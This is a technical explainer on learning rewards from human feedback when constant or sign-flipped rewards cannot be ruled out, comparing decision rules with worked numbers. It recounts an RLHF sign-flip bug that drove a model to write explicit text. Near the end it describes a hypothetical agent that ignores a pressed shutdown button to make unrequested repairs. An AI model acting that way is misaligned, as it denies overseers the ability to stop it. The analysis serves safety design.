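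Lazzati and Metelli also apply the measure to estimating how much better one policy is than another. The best estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences the set allows, and the uninformativeness is half the distance between them. With R, the rival and −R in the set, plan B's advantage over plan C lies between −4 and 4, so the estimate is 0 and the uninformativeness is 4. Without −R, the advantage lies between 1 and 4, so the estimate is 2.5 and the uninformativeness is 1.5. This range excludes zero, so the designer knows that B is better.

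In the simulation, Alice cares about three kinds of objects on a road. Six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, left a range from −0.62 to 1.02 for how much she prefers one driving policy to another. The estimate was 0.2 and the true value was 0.39. The feedback contained no errors, but it still didn't settle which policy she preferred.

### How often exclusion succeeds

The studies below either measure how good a single learned reward function was or show what a method can guarantee. None of them counts how often a method removed the degenerate members from a set.

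*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports the simulation that comes closest to directly testing a sign anchor. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans while also inferring what the demonstrator wants. The 12 simulated demonstrators included shortsighted, overconfident and noisy ones. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations in small grid worlds. An agent then planned with the inferred reward function, and the method's score was the share of the maximum true reward that the agent collected.

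| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| No anchor, planner and rewards trained together | 2.6% |
| No anchor, planner and rewards trained in turn | −3.9% |
| Planner starts out near-optimal, trained together | 86.4% |
| Planner starts out near-optimal, trained in turn | 85.0% |
| True rewards known for 7,000 of the demonstrations | 89.5% |

The failures look more like constant rewards than the negated rewards Shah and colleagues were worried about inferring. An agent maximising a negated reward would seek out the worst squares and score far below zero. The 2.6% score also doesn't seem to be an average of successes and reversals, since the margin of error over ten runs was only 3.7 points for each demonstrator. The score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained almost no information about what the demonstrators wanted.

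The method that scored 2.6% was nevertheless the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the same method with a near-optimal start. A designer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the useless reward function. The anchors worked well partly because they correctly assumed that the simulated demonstrators were all reasonably good at the task. The experiment doesn't show how well that assumption fits real people.

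Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask what a designer can guarantee if the behaviour model is slightly wrong. They use half the STARC distance, so a constant reward function is at distance 0.5 from every other reward function, and a negated reward function is at distance 1 from the original. They prove that under any continuous behaviour model, two reward functions can be almost 1 apart and still produce almost identical behaviour.

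Nearly constant rewards are hard to distinguish from their negations. If the three plans return 0.01, 0.004 and 0, a person with β at 0.5 picks A 33.4% of the time. Under the negation they pick it 33.2% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies could lead to mistaking one reward for the other. Requiring a minimum overall size for the rewards doesn't prevent this, because a large reward function can consist mostly of shaping. Requiring a minimum range of returns would exclude such pairs.

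Skalse and Abate also prove that if the designer's discount factor or model of the environment is wrong by any amount, the designer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, which is a slight overstatement, since uncorrelated rewards are 0.707 apart.

The two rooms can show how a small error does so much damage. Suppose pressing right gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 100, followed by a reward of 200 at the next step. At a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty and the later reward cancel, so pressing right is better by 1. At 0.49, the later reward is worth only 98, so pressing left is better by 1. If the person's discount factor is 0.49 and the designer assumes 0.5, the designer infers that pressing left is better. An agent that also plans with 0.5 then does the opposite of what the true reward function recommends at 0.5. The example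 needs rewards a hundred times larger than the difference in value between left and right, so the risk is smaller if the designer can rule out such rewards.

An error in the size of β is less harmful by comparison. If β is positive, the error only rescales the inferred reward function and doesn't change how it ranks policies. But if the set contains several reward functions, the new scale can still change the worst-case choice.

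Tests suggest that most current reward models have the right sign overall, but that some are little better than a constant in particular areas. *DualEval* (2026) checked two models against human choices between pairs of answers. On 195 coding questions, a proprietary model picked the human favourite 73.9% of the time and a public one 57.3%. Random guessing would do at least as well as the public model about 2% of the time. On mathematics, the proprietary model scored 87.5% and the public one 70.8%.

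Robot reward models show a similar pattern. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested its own model and an earlier one on 1,000 cases and reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.55 with human ratings. *Position* (2026) compared three models with human rankings of robots' attempts at various tasks. The models ordered 52–62% of pairs correctly when the task involved using a tool, and did somewhat better on pouring and reorienting objects.

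The rate of disputed labels is consistent with this. In the two preference datasets mentioned earlier, 20–25% of the labels conflicted with a checking model's output, well short of the half needed to reverse a reward. But these are averages, and a dataset with 20% of its labels reversed could have most of its labels on one topic reversed. The evidence supports trusting the overall sign of a reward model more than its sign on any particular topic.

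### A reversed reward in training

A mistake in the code can also introduce a negated reward after all the tests. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports one such mistake. A language model was being trained to continue stories in a positive and happy tone, using ratings that people gave during training, when a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward.

Normally this would have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a training penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. The researchers report that the model kept writing natural text while being optimized for the lowest possible ratings. They had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem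 only when training had finished.

Fluent output did not reveal the flipped sign in this case. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would also have missed the flip if it came after the reward model's output. The designer therefore has to test for a flip in the number that training actually maximises. One way is to feed in a few pairs of texts in which one is obviously better and confirm that it gets the higher number.

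The labellers could see that the output was terrible, but their low ratings reinforced it. The researchers suggest giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line.

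## Choosing when degenerate rewards remain

Sometimes the tests show that a constant or negated reward is still in the set, and the designer has no data or assumption that would remove it. The designer then has to change the decision rule or have the agent ask for help.

### Breaking the ties a constant leaves

Constants have no effect on minimax regret. A designer who prefers maximin can keep it by comparing tied plans on their next-worst return. With R, the rival and the zero reward in the set, the returns are:

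| Plan | Returns, lowest first |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 10 |
| B | 0, 4, 5 |
| C | 0, 0, 4 |

All three plans tie with a lowest return of 0. Their second-lowest returns are 2, 4 and 0, so the agent picks B, as it would have done without the zero reward. This works for a constant reward of any size, because it puts the same number in every plan's list and so doesn't affect their ranking.

With nearly constant rewards, the agent also needs a tolerance for ties. If the reward that returns −1, −1 and −0.99 replaces the zero reward, plan C has the best worst case by 0.01, so there is no exact tie to break. If the agent treats worst cases within 0.1 of the best as tied, it compares the next-worst returns and picks B. Each comparison that uses the tolerance lowers the agent's guaranteed return by at most 0.1.

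The method needs a finite list of candidates. In a box of rewards, there is always another candidate between the worst one and any other, so none is next-worst. Minimax regret still works there, but it lacks maximin's guarantee of the highest worst-case return. When the candidates are R and the rival, it picks A, which could return only 2, even though B returns at least 4.

### Copying the demonstrator

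When the set of possible rewards includes a negated reward, there is usually no tie to break. Suppose the designer measures gains over a demonstrator, and the set is symmetric, meaning that it contains −w whenever it contains the reward weights w. Let d be the agent's feature counts minus the demonstrator's.

1. The agent's gain is w·d under w and −w·d under −w. At least one of these is zero or less, so no policy has a worst-case gain above zero.
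2. The worst-case gain equals zero only if w·d = 0 for every w in the set.
3. If the weights in the set span every direction in feature space, this requires d = 0.

The only safe policy therefore collects every feature exactly as often as the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator carried out B and each plan has its own feature, the agent must carry out B. A lottery between A and C could also match the baseline in the earlier example because a set containing only R and −R spans just one direction.

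*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) shows that an early form of apprenticeship learning does this. Abbeel and Ng's method allows any reward weights of length 1 or less, which is a symmetric set. The agent's largest shortfall against the expert is then the straight-line distance between their feature counts. If a new environment makes an exact match impossible, the agent brings its feature counts as close to the expert's as it can.

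Syed and Schapire point out that matching the demonstrator keeps the agent from doing better than the demonstrator as well as from doing worse. More demonstrations only make the match closer.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, go further and allow every possible reward for every state and action. Without a penalty on extreme rewards, the learned policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. They consider this impractical because a finite sample omits most of what the expert might do, and the agent would have to avoid everything omitted. Their method therefore penalises differences smoothly. It trains a classifier, which supplies the worst-case reward, to tell the agent's actions from the expert's, while the agent learns to make its actions indistinguishable from the expert's.

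Imitation is a reasonable choice if the demonstrator is acceptable and nobody can determine the sign. It gives up any chance of doing better.

### A ball around a nominal reward

A designer who has some confidence in one reward function, r0, can admit only rewards near it. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that the worst-case return over a ball of radius p is the nominal return minus p times a measure of how concentrated the policy's visits are. Applying the same argument to gains over a baseline gives:

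worst-case gain = J(π, r0) − J(baseline, r0) − p × distance(π, baseline)

The distance depends on the shape of the ball. If each reward can be off by up to p, the distance is the total change in how often the agent collects each reward. Switching from plan B to plan A adds one A and removes one B, so the distance is 2. With r0 = (10, 4, 0) and B as the baseline, the worst-case gains are:

| Radius p | A | B | C | Choice |
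|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −8 | A |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | −12 | B |
| 10 | −14 | 0 | −24 | B |

If the ball contains any constant reward, no worst-case gain can exceed zero, so nothing beats the baseline. This first happens at p = 5, when the ball includes (5, 5, 5). At p = 10 it also includes the zero reward.

The baseline can become unbeatable even earlier. At p = 3 the ball reaches the reward (7, 7, 0), under which A is no better than B. Checking only for constant rewards would miss this, so it is safer to compute the worst-case gain of the best available policy.

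Gadot and colleagues argue against letting the errors in different states vary independently, because the set then grows quickly and the agent becomes too cautious. If the squares of the errors must instead add up to at most p², A beats B until p reaches 4.24.

Without a baseline, even a large ball may not affect the choice. When each reward can be off by p, the worst-case returns of plans A, B and C are 10 − p, 4 − p and −p, so maximin picks A whatever the radius. It picks A even at p = 20, when the ball contains −R, because the ball also contains rewards that lower the returns of B and C by just as much. The agent therefore chooses as if r0 were correct, and the worst-case rule gives it no protection.

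### Limiting correlation or angle

Liu and colleagues use a set in which every reward has correlation r with the proxy, and this set has a similar threshold. They also fix the spread of the rewards on the reference policy's behaviour, which excludes rewards that are the same at every step. If r is positive, the set also excludes the negation of each of its members, because negating a reward changes the sign of its correlation with the proxy.

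They prove a lower bound on the true gain over the reference policy. Let g be the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, and let D² be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the agent's visits depart from the reference policy's. The bound is:

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − g²)

Suppose the reference policy picks one of the three plans at random and the proxy is R. Always choosing A gives g = 1.30 and D² = 2, so the bound is 0.16 at r = 0.5 but −0.15 at r = 0.3. At r = 0.3 the agent can still guarantee a gain of 0.26 by choosing A with probability 5/7 and B otherwise, because this lottery moves away from random choice in exactly the direction the proxy favours. At r = 0 the set is symmetric and the bound is never positive, so the agent goes back to copying the reference policy.

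Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose management, among other tasks. Its worst-case returns were better than those of an earlier method that only penalises departures from the reference policy. A second version adds a sign anchor by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This version did worse when the test used features missing from training, while the general version's results barely changed.

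The choice of r is the weak point. Liu and colleagues say no principled method exists for choosing it, so they trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. But r describes how closely the proxy matches what people want, and comparing training runs can't measure that. A designer should set r, or the radius p, from evidence about the proxy before seeing which policy that value favours.

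In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure how far a proxy reward is from the true reward by the angle between them, after removing the parts of each that don't affect how policies compare. If the angle could be as large as θ, a change in behaviour is sure to help only if it lies within 90° − θ of the direction the proxy favours. When θ is 90°, no change is sure to help. They also derive an early-stopping rule that provably halts optimisation before a higher proxy score starts to reduce the true reward. Such a drop occurred in only 19.3% of their simulated cases, so stopping early will often give up real gains.

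### Adding a nominal term

The low-impact rule described earlier, which gives shutdown a value of zero under every candidate, has a variant that adds a small weight ε on a nominal utility u:

max over π of [ ε × expected u + worst case over the candidates ]

Here too, u is zero at shutdown. This solves the problem with constants. For example, suppose B is equivalent to shutdown, u is R, and the set contains R and a constant. A and B then tie at zero in the worst case, but the extra term adds 6ε to A's score, so the agent picks A.

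The term helps little against a full negation. With R and −R in the set, A scores 6ε − 6, which is positive only if ε exceeds 1. With ε that large, the agent follows the nominal utility and ignores the worst case. If the negation is one hundredth the size, A scores 6ε − 0.06, so the agent chooses A once ε exceeds 0.01.

The designer can calculate the risk in advance. Shutdown always scores zero, so the agent acts only if the weighted nominal gain is at least as large as the worst-case loss. The expected loss for any candidate is therefore at most ε times the nominal gain.

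The term would also break the tie in the earlier lane-change example. With a small weight on avoiding collisions, the safer policy ranks above an exact copy of the expert. Comparing next-worst gains gives the same ranking.

The rule can be dangerous if the agent learns that u is wrong only after pursuing u has lowered some candidate's value. Suppose that value is now −0.5 and a further action would restore it to zero. Stopping would leave the worst case at −0.5, so the rule favours the further action. If someone pressed a shutdown button at this point, the agent would start making repairs nobody asked for. A smaller ε limits the expected loss, but only if the agent calculates that loss correctly. The designer should make the stop mechanism independent of this calculation.

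### Regret over rewards that suit the demonstrator

When the sign of an effect is uncertain, minimax regret often leads to randomising. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows this for decisions about whether to treat people. If the data allow both a benefit and a harm, the best rule treats some people at random. If the rule can't randomise, it treats when the largest possible benefit exceeds the largest possible harm.

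Suppose the set contains R and −R/10, and plan A scores 10 higher than plan C under R. Choosing C has a regret of 10 if R is correct, and choosing A has a regret of 1 if −R/10 is correct. The agent minimises its maximum expected regret by choosing A with probability 10/11, which gives a regret of about 0.91. If the set contained −R instead of −R/10, the minimum would be 5.

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) applies minimax regret to learning from demonstrations. It uses only rewards under which the demonstrations score well, to avoid admitting both a reward function and its negation. The method trains a second policy to maximize the current reward, and estimates regret as the difference between that policy's score and the main policy's. It then adjusts the reward to increase this difference, with a penalty that keeps the demonstrations scoring well.

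Suppose the designer admits a reward only if the demonstrator's return under it is within t of the best possible. The demonstrator's shortfalls under R and −R add up to the range of R's returns, so both rewards can pass only if that range is at most 2t. For the three plans, t would have to be at least 5. If the demonstrator picks A and t is 3, then R, the rival and all constants pass, but −R fails because A falls short by 10 under it. Copying the demonstrator has a regret of at most t under every admitted reward, so the minimax regret is also at most t.

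In one of Zhou and Li's examples, the agent must reach each of two states with probability above one half. The reward function that best fits the demonstrations rewards only one of the states, and its optimal policy reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. A policy chosen by minimax regret over a looser set of rewards completes the task. Zhou and Li also gave agents ten demonstrations of crossing a maze with one wall, then trained them in mazes with a different layout. Their method did better in the new mazes than standard imitation methods.

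These tests support using several plausible rewards, but they don't cover what happens when a negated reward passes the screening. The threshold t is also hard to choose, because Zhou and Li's guarantee depends on the gap in return between the best policy and one that barely succeeds, and a designer who doesn't know the reward can't measure that gap. The screening is also a sign anchor, because it assumes that the demonstrator does well under the true reward.

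### Asking, or offering several plans

If R and −R are both in the set, a trusted answer to "Is A better than C?" helps more than any change of rule. If the answer is right 95% of the time, an agent that follows it gains an average of 5.5 over the baseline B when R is true and 3.5 when −R is true. The worst-case average gain rises from 0 to 3.5, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the gain by less than 3.5. Following the answer beats B on average under either reward if the answer is right more than 60% of the time.

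The designer should make the question a fixed step, because an agent that applies maximin to raw returns may assign no value to asking it. This happened in the earlier case, where the agent chose C regardless of the signal.

Asking questions also helps when the possible rewards form a ball. At p = 4, plan A has a worst-case gain of −2 because the ball contains (6, 8, 0). If a trusted person says that A is at least 1 better than B, the designer can remove every reward that contradicts this, including (6, 8, 0), and A's worst-case gain becomes 1.

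The agent could also prepare several answers. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study systems that return k responses and get credit for the best one. In their simplest example, one of two responses is right, and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. A system that returns only one response has to work out which one the demonstrator gives more often, while a system that returns both always includes the right one.

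This advantage is provably general. To come within ε of an imperfect demonstrator, a system that returns one response can need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε², while a system that returns two or more needs a number proportional to 1/ε. For an error of 0.01, that means 10,000 demonstrations compared with 100, before other factors. The improvement remains even if a single policy has to match the demonstrator under every reward in the set.

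Suppose the agent may propose two of the three plans, and the reward set contains R, the rival and −R. If it proposes A and C, the better of the two under each reward is optimal for R and −R and falls short by only 1 for the rival, compared with a maximum regret of 6 when the agent carried out a single plan.

Proposing both A and C in effect asks a person which is better. It is a usable hedge only if the agent can propose plans without carrying them out and someone can pick the right one. This works for drafts of a document, but not for a robot that has to turn left or right immediately. Picking between A and C at random brings back the coin flip, and picking with a reward model whose sign is in doubt is no better. Chakraborty and Ma assume a known, finite set of rewards and leave imperfect selection as an open problem.

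### A decision procedure

1. Find which candidate sets the worst case for each plan under consideration. If it is constant or nearly so, compare next-worst returns with a small tolerance, or switch to minimax regret if the candidates' units are comparable.
2. If a negation sets it, work out what a trusted comparison would be worth. Ask if the answer is worth its cost. If the person can judge plans before anything happens, show them a few that between them suit every candidate.
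3. If nobody can answer but the demonstrator is known to come within t of the best return, remove every reward that breaks this limit and apply minimax regret to the rest.
4. If the designer trusts a nominal reward instead, set p or r from evidence about its errors. Let the agent depart from an acceptable baseline only if the worst-case gain is positive.
5. If no policy passes that test, have the agent follow the baseline. A small weight on the nominal reward can choose between policies that tie with it.
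6. If there is no acceptable baseline either, don't let the agent act until someone can supply the sign.
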